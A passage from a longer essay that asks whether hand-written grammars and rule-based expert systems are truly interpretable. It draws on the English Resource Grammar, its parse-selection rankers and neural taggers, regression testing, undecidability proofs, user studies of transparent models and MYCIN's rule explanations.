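A grammar's rules determine which readings a sentence can have, and most sentences have more than one. Even "The dog barks" has two in the hand-written English Resource Grammar, as Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez (2023) show in *Revisiting Supertagging for Faster HPSG Parsing*. In one, a dog is barking. In the other, "barks" is a plural noun and the three words form a noun phrase, like "the dog bowls". Hardly anyone would think of the second reading, but the rules that allow "the dog bowls" also allow it.

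Longer sentences have many more readings. Ben-Gera, Zhang and Kordoni report in *Semantic Feature Engineering for Enhancing Disambiguation Performance in Deep Linguistic Processing* that parsers using this grammar often return thousands of readings for a single sentence. In their data, even the name "Norwegian Mountain Museum" has 29 readings. In one, "Norwegian" describes the museum, and in another it describes the mountain.

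Ambiguity tends to grow as a grammar improves, because a new rule for one kind of sentence usually fits parts of other sentences too. *Active learning for HPSG parse selection*, by Baldridge and Osborne, gives figures for Redwoods, a treebank that stores the English Resource Grammar's analyses of each sentence and marks the right one. Between the first and third versions, the average number of analyses per ambiguous sentence rose from 9.7 to 58.0, while the average sentence length grew only from 7.9 to 9.3 words. Baldridge and Osborne attribute the increase to the grammar's better coverage of difficult sentences. They also write that the grammar "has no means to prefer some analyses over others", because it is purely symbolic.

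### Scoring the readings

Researchers call the choice between analyses parse selection, and they usually leave it to a ranker, a statistical model trained on choices that people made. *Cross-Domain Effects on Parse Selection for Precision Grammars* (MacKinlay, Dridan and colleagues, 2010) describes the procedure for Redwoods. The annotator accepts or rejects the points on which the analyses differ, such as whether a particular rule applies to a particular phrase, until the right analysis is clear. A training program then weights features of the analyses so that the model gives the accepted ones a higher probability than the rejected ones.

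A feature is any property of an analysis that a program can count, most often a rule together with the rules around it. *Feature Selection for a Rich HPSG Grammar Using Decision Trees*, by Toutanova and Manning, gives the example "Let us see". One feature of its analysis can be that the rule joining "let" to "us" is below a second use of the same rule, which is below the rule for imperatives.

The usual ranker is a log-linear model. It calculates a score for each analysis t and turns the scores into probabilities:

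score(t) = w₁·f₁(t) + w₂·f₂(t) + …

P(t | s) = exp(score(t)) / Σ exp(score(t′))

Here f₁(t) is the number of times the first feature occurs in the analysis t, and w₁ is that feature's weight. The sum in the second line runs over all analyses t′ of the sentence s, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take two readings of "Norwegian Mountain Museum" and a ranker with three features (the weights are made up):

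| Feature | Weight | "Norwegian" describes the museum | "Norwegian" describes the mountain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nouns form a compound | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| An adjective describes a compound | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| An adjective describes a single noun | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **2.0** | **1.5** |

Since exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.5) about 4.48, the first reading gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48), or 62 percent, and the second gets 38 percent, so the program reports a Norwegian museum. If training on other sentences had given the third feature a weight of 1.3 instead of 0.7, the second reading would have scored 2.1 and received about 52 percent, and the program would have reported a museum of Norwegian mountains. The grammar and the two derivations are the same in both cases.

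### How often the top-ranked reading is right

In an early test, Toutanova and Manning's best ranker put the right analysis first for 83 percent of sentences. These came from spoken conversations and had 7.3 analyses on average, and a random choice would have been right for 26 percent. By 2005, when Redwoods had become more ambiguous, rankers reached just over 76 percent. Written text is much harder:

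| Text | Average number of analyses | Right analysis ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, first version of Redwoods (Baldridge and Osborne) | 9.7 | 82% |
| Conversations, third version of Redwoods (Baldridge and Osborne) | 58.0 | 75% |
| Hiking brochures (MacKinlay and colleagues) | 230 | 52.5% |
| Wikipedia articles (MacKinlay and colleagues) | 261 | 44.1% |

The last two averages are too low because MacKinlay and colleagues counted at most 500 analyses per sentence. On Wikipedia, the ranker's accuracy fell with length, from 87 percent for items with fewer than five words, many of them article titles, to 20 percent for sentences with 20 to 24 words.

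MacKinlay and colleagues also tested the ranker's contribution separately from the grammar's. They kept the grammar fixed and swapped the training texts, so that a ranker trained on hiking brochures chose between analyses of Wikipedia sentences, and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 44.1 to 33.6 percent on Wikipedia and from 52.5 to 36.7 percent on the brochures. The program therefore gave a different answer for many sentences even though no grammar rule had changed. Someone who had read only the grammar could not have predicted which sentences would be affected.

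The gap remains in newer versions. Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez report that the grammar's 2023 release provides a correct analysis for 93.8 percent of the sentences in its treebanks. In their parsing tests, the standard parser's top-ranked analysis had exactly the right meaning for an average of 33 percent of sentences. Poor ranking explains only part of the gap, because the parser also ran out of memory on some long sentences and produced nothing. Exact match is also a strict measure, since a single wrong detail in a long sentence counts as failure. The same parser scored 0.74 out of 1 on a measure that gives credit for each correct relation between words.

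### Neural networks in the pipeline

Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez raised the 33 percent to 42 percent by adding a neural network, a tagger they built from an early language model called BERT. The tagger runs before the parser and assigns each word in the sentence one of 1,299 types. For "barks" it might pick a type of verb. The parser then deletes all other entries for that word, so it never produces the reading with the plural noun.

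The tagger chose the right type for 96 percent of words. The test sentences averaged almost 17 words, so if errors fell at random, about half of the sentences would contain at least one. A single wrong type usually prevents the parser from finding the right analysis, and when the researchers applied every tag, exact matches fell to 26 percent. Exact matches reached 42 percent only after the researchers exempted 15 types that the tagger tended to get wrong. The parser also became about three times as fast.

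A reading that the tagger has removed doesn't appear among the rejected analyses, and its absence doesn't show whether the grammar would have allowed it. An auditor can find out by switching the tagger off and parsing the sentence again. For the hardest sentences, a full search needs at least 54 gigabytes of memory and can take several minutes per sentence. Even if the search finds the reading, the auditor still doesn't know why the tagger removed it, because the reason lies in BERT's weights.

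Fluid Construction Grammar, the framework behind the grammar of 40,688 constructions, has a similar difficulty. Several constructions usually fit at each step of an analysis, and some lead to a dead end. Van Eecke, Nevens and Beuls (2022) point out in *Neural heuristics for scaling constructional language processing* that the number of possible sequences of constructions grows so fast that a program with a large grammar cannot try them all. The program therefore needs a heuristic, a rule of thumb about what to try next.

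The heuristic can be perfectly readable. Moerman, Van Eecke and Beuls (2024), in *Evaluating Large-Scale Construction Grammars on the Tasks of Semantic Frame Extraction*, compared three:

- Try the constructions that occurred most often in training.
- Try the constructions with the strongest links to those already used.
- Prefer analyses that connect words standing close together.

The second did best overall, and the third worked well for verbs of wanting and needing. The first did badly with most kinds of verb. For a group that includes "remain" and "stay", grammars using it scored on average 0.38 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) than grammars using one of the other two. As with the hiking brochures, much of the result depended on something outside the constructions, but in this case anyone can read what it was.

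Van Eecke and colleagues replaced such rules with neural networks, which estimate at each step how likely a construction is to lead to a complete analysis. They tested the method on CLEVR, a collection of questions about pictures of simple objects, and it reduced the number of attempts and the computing time. If a sentence has only one complete analysis, the network affects only how quickly the program finds it, so an inspector can ignore the network. If there are several, the network's estimates can determine which one the program finds first and reports.

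In the 2026 grammar, a neural parser makes some of the choices before the search begins, because it divides the sentence into phrases and passes on only one tree. Consider "She hit the man with the umbrella". If the parser puts "with the umbrella" inside the phrase about the man, the constructions that would make the umbrella the weapon normally no longer fit. The trace shows every step that followed from the parser's decision, but not how the parser made it. Van Eecke and Beuls call this dependence on the parser the main limitation of their method. It can introduce errors that later steps have trouble correcting.

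Some choices remain open even when the tree is right. For "Jesus taught the people in the Temple area every day", the smaller grammar used by Verheyen and colleagues produces two analyses and rates them as equally good. In one, the people are the students, and in the other they are the material being taught, like "Sunday School" in the training sentence "Her mother taught Sunday School for 50 years". Both constructions come from real examples, and both analyses arrange the phrases in the same way.

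Verheyen and colleagues use word vectors to choose between the readings. Their program adds the vectors for "the" and "people" and compares the sum with an average of the phrases that filled each role in the training text. The sum's similarity to the average for students is 0.93, considerably higher than its similarity to the average for school subjects, so the program picks the right reading. An inspector can look up the phrases behind each average, and anyone can follow the reason that "the people" are more like students than like a subject. But the 0.93 comes from vectors of 100 numbers with no individual meaning. If the program had picked the wrong reading, the inspector could have seen that the similarity was too high but not which property of the words caused this.

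Verheyen and colleagues expect computational construction grammar to become a hybrid of symbols and vectors. They have demonstrated their prototype on single examples, so it is unclear how often the vectors would determine which reading is chosen in practice.

### "Why is this possible?" and "Why this one?"

Defenders of symbolic grammars can reply that a ranker is a small addition. A log-linear model multiplies the count of each named feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the rejected analyses are still available for comparison. An LLM offers much less, since it lists alternative tokens rather than alternative readings.

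Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the inspector wants to know. The derivation fully explains why a reading is possible. It records the rules that let "Norwegian" describe the mountain, a linguist can object to any of them, and the explanation stays the same whichever ranker the program uses. If the grammar should not allow the reading, the derivation is the right place to look for the mistake.

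The defenders are right that the program's choice of reading can also be explained exactly, as long as a log-linear ranker made it. In the museum example, the first reading scored 0.5 higher, which is the difference between the weights 1.2 and 0.7. The feature for compounds didn't affect the choice, because it adds 0.8 to both readings. A program could print such a comparison for any two analyses of any sentence. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, had to experiment on a small LLM to get even a partial account of how it chooses between "is" and "are".

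The comparison explains less than it seems to, though. The weight is 1.2 because that value, together with all the others, fitted the annotators' choices well, but other sets of weights may fit about equally well. Baldridge and Osborne trained four rankers on the same sentences, using two training methods and two sets of features. On the third version of Redwoods, their accuracies ranged from 72 to 75 percent, yet any two disagreed on roughly a fifth of the sentences. Each ranker's choice can be traced to a precise calculation, but nothing in the grammar favours one calculation over another.

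The features also don't always correspond to reasons a person would give. Toutanova and Manning's ranker misread "Is anywhere from two thirty to five on Thursday fine?" by grouping "five on Thursday" together, as if only the end of the period fell on that day. The weights would show which combinations of rules led to this choice. But Toutanova and Manning think the right choice may require common knowledge about the world, or a feature that detects parallel phrases. The ranker had neither, and a list of its features would not show what was missing.

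Ben-Gera and colleagues trained a ranker only on relations such as "Norwegian describes museum", which are easier to interpret than a stack of rule names, but it was less accurate than a ranker that used rule names. It put the right analysis first for 41 percent of sentences in hiking texts and 26 percent on Wikipedia, compared with 60 and 46 percent for the ranker that used rule names. A ranker that combined both kinds of feature did slightly better than the one that used rule names alone.

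Some weights also reflect annotators' mistakes. When Toutanova and Manning examined a sample of their ranker's errors, they traced about 40 percent to wrong or inconsistent annotation. Sometimes the ranker was right and the treebank was wrong, and sometimes training had fitted the weights to an annotator's mistake. An auditor could in principle check for such mistakes, because Redwoods records which analysis the annotator accepted for each sentence. But each weight depends on thousands of sentences, so the auditor would have to correct the suspicious ones and retrain the ranker to see what changed.

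The list of rejected analyses is useful because a person who checks the ten best readings would catch many of the ranker's mistakes. In the tests by MacKinlay and colleagues, the top analysis was right for 44 percent of Wikipedia sentences, while the right analysis was among the top ten for 74 percent. However, the list isn't always complete. Annotators see at most 500 analyses, chosen by an earlier ranker, and about 45 percent of the Wikipedia sentences reached that limit. If the right reading ranked 501st, neither the annotator nor a later auditor would find it on the list, even though the grammar allows it.

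Premise 2, that recorded steps account for every output, is therefore true of how each analysis was derived. The choice between analyses needs a separate record, which a system with a log-linear ranker can easily provide by saving the features and weights along with the derivation. A system with a neural tagger or parser can also save that network's decisions, but an auditor could learn from them only where the network intervened.

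## Can people predict what a grammar of thousands of rules will do?

A person has to know which analyses a grammar allows before they can predict which one a program will report. Working that out takes a minute for the six-rule grammar behind "this dog runs", but is much harder for the English Resource Grammar. Linguists, chiefly Dan Flickinger of Stanford University, have been writing that grammar by hand since the early 1990s. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) calls it the largest available formal grammar of any language, measured by how much ordinary text it covers.

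Three papers give the grammar's size at different times: *Towards Holistic Testing* (Oepen, Flickinger and Bond, 2004), *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution* (Flickinger, 2018) and *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger, 2024).

| Version | Word entries | Lexical types | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 9,954 | 580 | 94 |
| 2014 | 38,000 | 1,250 | 290 |
| 2018 | 40,000 | 1,400 | 360 |
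| July 2024 | 45,000 | 1,400 | 402 |

In the 2018 version, 250 of the rules are syntactic, meaning they build phrases, and the other 110 deal with word forms and punctuation. By 2024 there were 300 syntactic rules. Some lexical types, which are classes of words that behave alike, are tiny. *Computational linguistics and grammar engineering* (Bender and Emerson, 2021) mentions the type for "incumbent", which needs an empty "it", a phrase with "on" or "upon", and an infinitive, as in "It is incumbent on you to speak plainly".

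The types form a hierarchy. Grammar writers try to state each constraint only once, on a general type, and all the types below inherit it. This makes constraints easier to find and correct, but a small edit can have wide effects. For example, changing a constraint that all verbs share would alter all 470 verb types.

Even people who know the rules well don't foresee what the rules allow in combination. The 2018 grammar gives 21 readings for "My favorite town criers speak clearly", a sentence that seems to have one meaning. In one reading, town criers clearly speak "my favorite", perhaps a language. According to Bender and Emerson, even linguists miss most ambiguity, and its scale only became clear once large grammars existed.

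A grammar can be just as surprising when it produces sentences. DELPH-IN is an international group that develops grammars of this kind. In March 2026, its user forum had at least three threads about a grammar that analysed a sentence but did not produce the same sentence when users gave it the resulting meaning.

### How the author finds out what changed

In a 2018 study, Flickinger compared that year's version of the grammar with the 2014 version by counting how often particular rules appear in the analyses that each version gave to the same 58,000 or so sentences of the Redwoods treebank. Flickinger did not try to work out the differences in behaviour from the rules themselves.

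The ordinary passive ("The cat was chased by the dog") appeared in 10,151 sentences in the older treebank and 11,039 in the newer one. Flickinger could not tell whether the rules for passives had improved, because the newer grammar handled more sentences overall and some of those contained a passive. In an essay about open-source software, for example, the share of sentences with a verified analysis rose from 79 to 93 percent, and the number with an ordinary passive rose from 137 to 174. The cause is clear only for a rare type of passive ("That author is looked up to by everyone"), which went from no sentences to three because the older grammar had no analysis for it.

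Flickinger describes the changes to a hand-written grammar over long periods as "often murky". Flickinger is the grammar's main author and was writing about four years of work on it, and an outside auditor would start with far less knowledge. However, this description is of the combined effect of many edits, and a single edit is easier to follow.

### The plural compound edit

The first noun in an English compound is usually singular. People say "flower garden", not "flowers garden", even if the garden contains many flowers. But they also say "systems analyst" and "weapons production". The 2014 grammar had no general rule for such plurals. Its authors had listed common ones, such as "systems", in the lexicon as possible first nouns, and the grammar could not use any other plural this way.

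For the 2018 version, the grammar writers added general rules. In the notation of the toy grammar, the main idea is roughly:

N → N[NUM=plural] N

Further rules cover nouns joined by "and", as in "health and family welfare agencies". The new treebank has 1,055 sentences whose analyses use these rules, and Flickinger estimates that many if not most of them had no correct analysis before. As a result, however, the grammar now also accepts "flowers garden", which is an error by its own standard. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) explains that the grammar's designers want it to reject strings that are not well-formed English.

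Flickinger knew about this drawback and accepted it. Anyone who reads the simplified rule can also predict it, because the rule doesn't distinguish "systems" from "flowers". It is much harder to predict how the rule will interact with the rest of the grammar. For example, "the dogs bark" gets the same kind of unwanted second reading that "the dog barks" already had, unless another constraint prevents it. To find out how often such readings occur, and whether the ranker ever ranks them first, someone has to run the grammar on a lot of text.

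This is a problem for premise 3, that a person can change a faulty unit without disturbing the rest. The edit involved only a few rules, but it changed the status of every plural noun in the lexicon. An outsider would not have learned of the change from the documentation either. The release notes in DELPH-IN's *English Resource Grammar* list several constructions that were new in 2018, including the one in "She walked out of the casino a rich woman", but they don't mention plural compounds.

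### Regression tests

Grammar writers deal with side effects by regression testing, which means running the same sentences again after a change and looking for differences. Oepen and colleagues explain that this is necessary because several projects use the same grammar, and an adjustment for one project can add or remove analyses of another project's sentences.

In their procedure, a program parses the test sentences with the latest version of the grammar about every two weeks. It then reapplies the decisions that annotators made earlier, for instance that "on Tuesday" belongs with "meet" in "Do you want to meet on Tuesday?" If these decisions still single out one analysis, nobody needs to look at the sentence. If they leave several analyses or none, a person makes the missing decisions, and the mismatch helps the grammar writer see what the edit did. When Oepen and colleagues updated two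 batches of sentences this way, 59 percent of one batch and 96 percent of the other needed no new decision.

By 2024, the treebank had grown to 114,205 sentences. Grammar writers also use test suites, collections of sentences they have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Bender and Emerson say the suites reveal unexpected side effects, such as when a new analysis of one phenomenon breaks the analysis of another.

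All of this is testing from outside, and a company can test an LLM the same way. The grammar's advantage comes after a test fails, because developers can compare the old and new derivations and find the rule responsible. Readable rules therefore help more with diagnosing errors than with predicting them.

The tests also miss some problems. Hardly anyone writes "flowers garden", so a collection of real text is unlikely to show that the grammar accepts it. A sentence for which the grammar finds no correct analysis can't enter the treebank. Test suites fill some of these gaps. The treebank now includes 15,372 examples from the *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, an 1,800-page reference work. About 1,200 of them show what English speakers do not say, but these only cover mistakes that somebody thought of.

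### The long tail

Most units of a large grammar are rarely used. In the construction grammar that Van Eecke and Beuls published in 2026, 48.4 percent of the 40,688 constructions occurred only once in the training text. The share was 61 percent among sentence patterns. A construction's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, a pattern called Zipf's law that also describes how often words occur. If the most common construction occurs 10,000 times, the hundredth most common occurs about 100 times and the ten-thousandth about once.

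An inspector who spent one minute on each construction would need 678 hours, or 17 working weeks, to read them all. Almost half of that time would go to constructions with only one example. From a single example, the inspector can't easily tell whether a pattern is rare but genuine or comes from an annotation mistake.

Although these constructions together account for less than 2 percent of all uses in the training text, they help show how much the grammar is still missing. Good-Turing estimation, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next item is of a new kind at about the share of items so far whose kind has occurred only once. For the sentence patterns, this share is 13,865 out of 372,527, or 3.7 percent. In similar text, about one item in 27 would therefore need a pattern that the grammar does not contain, and an inspector could not find out which patterns those are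 by reading the grammar.

The English Resource Grammar also has a long tail of rarely used rules. According to Flickinger, the rule that joins a word to its complement, such as a verb to its object, occurs 557,081 times in the treebank. Thirty of the 300 syntactic rules occur fewer than ten times, and the rule for years written out in words ("two thousand three") occurs twice. Of the 1,400 lexical types, 242 never occur. If an edit damaged one of those types, checking the grammar against the treebank would not reveal it.

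### What no program can decide

A program might be able to examine a grammar that human readers can't, but mathematicians have proved that no program can answer certain questions correctly for every grammar. The best-known results concern context-free grammars, in which each rule replaces one symbol regardless of its neighbors, as in the six-rule grammar. In the early 1960s, mathematicians proved that no algorithm can decide for every context-free grammar whether it is ambiguous, meaning that some sentence has two derivations. No algorithm can decide for every pair of context-free grammars whether they generate the same sentences, either.

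The proof for ambiguity uses a puzzle with tiles. Each tile has one string on top and another below. The player must lay tiles in a row, using each as many times as they like, so that the top and bottom rows spell the same string. Suppose tile 1 has "a" above "ab", and tile 2 has "bb" above "b". Placing tile 1 before tile 2 solves the puzzle, because both rows spell "abb". The logician Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

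Any such puzzle can be turned into a grammar (the vertical bar separates alternatives):

```
S  →  A | B
A  →  a A 1  | bb A 2 | a 1  | bb 2
B  →  ab B 1 | b B 2  | ab 1 | b 2
```

A produces what the top row spells, followed by the tile numbers in reverse order, and B does the same for the bottom row. The solution gives "abb21" in both cases:

S ⇒ A ⇒ a A 1 ⇒ a bb 2 1

S ⇒ B ⇒ ab B 1 ⇒ ab b 2 1

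The string has two derivations, so the grammar is ambiguous. A grammar built this way is ambiguous exactly when its puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could tell whether any given grammar is ambiguous would therefore solve Post's problem, which no algorithm can do.

The result about pairs of grammars means that no tool can confirm in every case that a grammar still accepts exactly the same sentences after its maintainers tidy it up. A program can compare the two versions on longer and longer strings, and it will eventually find a difference if there is one, but otherwise it will never finish. These results are about grammars in general, though, and particular cases can be easy, as with the six-rule grammar, which anyone can see is unambiguous.

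Unrestricted unification grammars are worse. As Bender and Emerson point out, the formalism behind the English Resource Grammar is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation. For grammars of this kind in general, no algorithm can even decide whether a grammar accepts a given sentence. The English Resource Grammar avoids this problem because its parser only has to deal with a limited number of different feature structures. If that number is C, the parsing time for a sentence of n words is at worst proportional to:

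C² · n^(ρ+1)

Here ρ is the largest number of parts that a rule combines. If no rule combines more than two parts, doubling the length of a sentence multiplies the worst case by eight. The parser always finishes, although C can be very large.

Several useful questions remain decidable for every context-free grammar:

- Does the grammar accept this sentence?
- Can this rule ever be part of a complete sentence?
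- Does the grammar accept any sentence in which "these" comes directly before "dog"?

The answer to the third question covers infinitely many sentences, as the missing link for "explain" did. The same method would work for a unification grammar with a limited number of feature structures if someone first expanded it into a context-free grammar, but the English Resource Grammar's expansion could be impractically large.

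The limits on grammars give LLMs no advantage. Trying every possible input is infeasible for both, even though the number is finite for an LLM with a maximum input length and for a grammar if one only considers sentences up to a certain length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens. An LLM also normally gives every token a probability above zero, so it could write any text unless other software blocks some of its choices.

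### Experiments with transparent models

Researchers can also measure whether people can predict what a readable model will do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did so in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw how it worked, for instance that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features. Everyone got the same prediction for each apartment, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

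In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess what the model would predict, which tests what Lipton calls simulatability. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed best, but those who saw the eight-feature model's coefficients guessed worse than people who saw no coefficients.

The researchers also tested whether people noticed a serious error. They included a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the model priced much too high.

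| Experiment | People | What was special | Effect of seeing the coefficients on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the people got a warning about the unusual rooms | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

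Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. This fits the results of the third and fourth experiments, in which something else drew people's attention to the apartment.

Yet the researchers had designed the trap by reading the coefficients and seeing that the model would overvalue additional bathrooms. They write that this analysis would have been harder with a black box. The coefficients hindered laypeople who were estimating one price after another, but they helped experts who were looking for weaknesses, which is closer to what an auditor does.

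Newer studies are somewhat more favourable to transparency, but they don't settle the matter. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see inside a model made slightly smaller errors on average than those who couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a readable model that predicted bicycle rentals. They had trained it on too little data, so it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind. The participants' estimates were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. When asked where the model was badly wrong, they chose the right answer 33 percent of the time, against 17 percent by chance. All of them saw graphs of how the model worked, so the experiment can't show how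 much the graphs helped.

These linear models use all their coefficients every time and add up the results, whereas a grammar applies only a few of its many rules, and what one rule does depends on which others apply. If eight coefficients are too many to simulate, it seems unlikely that anyone could simulate 402 rules and 45,000 word entries. However, the participants had to do arithmetic in their heads, which reading a grammar rule doesn't require.

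Experiments on formal logic are a closer match. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people explicit rules for a player in a simulated game of capture the flag, and asked whether the rules would keep the player safe and let it complete its task. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time, such as never entering a certain area before reaching another. Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, even though some had experience with formal methods. In MIT News, Siu called the results "bad news" for researchers who had claimed that formal methods make systems interpretable.

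In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to improve on this with active learning, a common teaching method. Accuracy was 65 percent overall, with no significant difference between people who had practised this way and people who had not. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues document misunderstandings of a related logic even among people who already knew it.

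The participants in the capture-the-flag studies had to work out what several precise rules would allow in combination, as someone trying to predict a grammar must. A linguist has advantages over them, such as years of practice with the notation and a native speaker's sense of which sentences are acceptable. None of these experiments involved a grammar or a comparison with an LLM, so they don't test premise 5 directly, but they give a reason to doubt that people can predict a system's behaviour just because each of its rules is exact and readable.

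## Does a rule say what it means and why it is there?

A person can understand exactly what a rule does without knowing why anyone wrote it. Researchers at Stanford University ran into this problem with MYCIN, a program they developed in the 1970s to identify infections and recommend antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning it applied rules obtained from human specialists. Its rules were as explicit as a grammar's, and its makers wanted doctors to be able to read them.

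### How MYCIN explained its advice

MYCIN's researchers built every rule from a library of 60 basic elements and gave each element a template for turning it into English, so the program could print its rules in a form that doctors understood, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Rule 9 reads roughly: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion when the conditions definitely hold.

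This feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, an account by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that an English version would help doctors. In later versions, a doctor could type WHY whenever the program asked a question, and HOW to see what had led to an earlier conclusion.

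William Clancey, who worked on these explanations, reproduces a consultation in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. The program asks whether a patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times, and the program displays three rules in turn:

1. If J. Smith is not a compromised host, then J. Smith is not immunosuppressed (rule 343).
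2. If J. Smith is not immunosuppressed, then J. Smith has not received corticosteroids (rule 395).
3. If J. Smith has bacterial meningitis and is receiving corticosteroids, the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4) or one of two other bacteria (rule 543, slightly shortened).

These answers are accurate because they show the rules the program was applying at that moment. But the program treated WHY only as a question about which rule needed the information and what that rule would conclude. A doctor could not learn from MYCIN why steroids point to *E. coli*. Clancey explains that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

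### The tetracycline rule

Clancey noticed the gap while working on GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. MYCIN had done well in formal evaluations, and its makers assumed that students would understand the experts' rules and find them useful. But GUIDON could not show students why a rule was correct, because MYCIN had no record of the reasons.

Clancey's main example is a rule of one line: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline is an antibiotic. Clancey fills in the reasoning as follows:

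```
a young child takes tetracycline
→ the drug builds up in growing bones (chelation)
→ the child's teeth become discoloured
→ this is an undesirable change in the body
→ don't prescribe tetracycline
```

The rule contains only the first and last steps. The steps in between are partly chemical and partly social, since the harm to the child is blackened permanent teeth. These steps hardly ever change from one patient to the next, so the program could give good advice without them.

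The reasons for a rule matter in unusual cases. Tetracycline can discolour a young child's teeth, but an infection might kill the child, so a doctor who knows why the rule forbids the drug may decide to break it. Someone who has only the rule can't make that judgement, because the rule would be the same if tetracycline were fatal to children. The age limit is just as hard to assess. Clancey (1982) gives it as eight years in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, but a later recollection gives it as seven, and nothing in the rule indicates which number is right or whether the difference matters.

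It is also unclear how much of the reasoning a program should store. A full explanation of the tetracycline rule would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that people are satisfied once an explanation connects to something they already accept, such as that people don't want black teeth. Clancey's group also asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, and very often the doctors couldn't.

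### What the order of the conditions hides

Clancey distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules leave out or conceal. Support is the justification of a rule. Structure is how the concepts are related, for example that *E. coli* is a bacterium, which no MYCIN rule states. Strategy is the plan for what to investigate first. Rule 535 shows how strategy can hide in a rule. It has five conditions:

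1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, the rule suggests two bacteria that may be the cause. MYCIN checked the conditions from top to bottom and asked the doctor for whatever it didn't know, so their order determined its questions, even though order makes no logical difference when conditions are joined by "and". The fourth condition comes before the fifth to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, and is not evidence about bacteria. The first and third conditions contain a diagnostic plan to establish the type of infection before looking for its cause. All five have the same format, so a reader can't tell from the rule which of them are medical evidence.

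The order of the rules themselves had no such purpose. MYCIN tried them by number, and they were numbered in the order they were entered, so there was no medical reason why the program considered alcoholism before steroids. The certainty factors were also ambiguous, because in many rules they combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was not to miss it.

When Clancey's group reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the rules' original writers to work out what the conditions were for. Clancey also reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify. These difficulties count against premise 3, that a person can find a faulty unit and change it locally.

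However, researchers can add reasons to an explicit system. Clancey describes a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the stages of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel, multiply and cause symptoms. Its explanation for the link between alcoholism and one type of bacterium was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences.

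### Reasons are not proofs

In 1982, Clancey regarded such explanations as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He revised this view in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), because people can produce any number of arguments for or against a rule, and which ones seem convincing depends on the circumstances. He came to see a justification as a design rationale, which should describe what went wrong when people used the previous version. For the tetracycline rule, this might be a note that the program had recommended the drug for a five-year-old. A reader would learn what problem the rule's author wanted to solve, but the solution could still be wrong.

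In the 1970s, Clancey labeled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993, Clancey thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned about labels of this kind in 1976. In a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, a name that assumes what the researcher ought to demonstrate. He recommends calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that it carries out some part of understanding. He calls names that describe what a programmer hopes for "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell also finds them in research on neural networks, for instance in tests named after "reading comprehension" that measure only a narrow version of it.

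McDermott's article also criticises programs that store a fact such as "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between two labels. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, takes the renaming further by replacing every label with a code, which gives G1071(G1072, G1073). A reader can no longer tell whether this concerns happiness or hamburgers, and the essay concludes that the English names "don't grow back" once deleted.

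### Renaming a grammar

The six-rule grammar for "this dog runs" looks like this with codes in place of its category names:

```
G1  →  G2 G3
G2  →  G4 G5
G3  →  G6
G4  →  this
G5  →  dog
G6  →  runs
```

A program that uses these rules behaves exactly as before. It rewrites G1 as G2 G3, then as G4 G5 G3, and reaches "this dog runs" in the same number of steps. It never used the fact that NP is short for "noun phrase".

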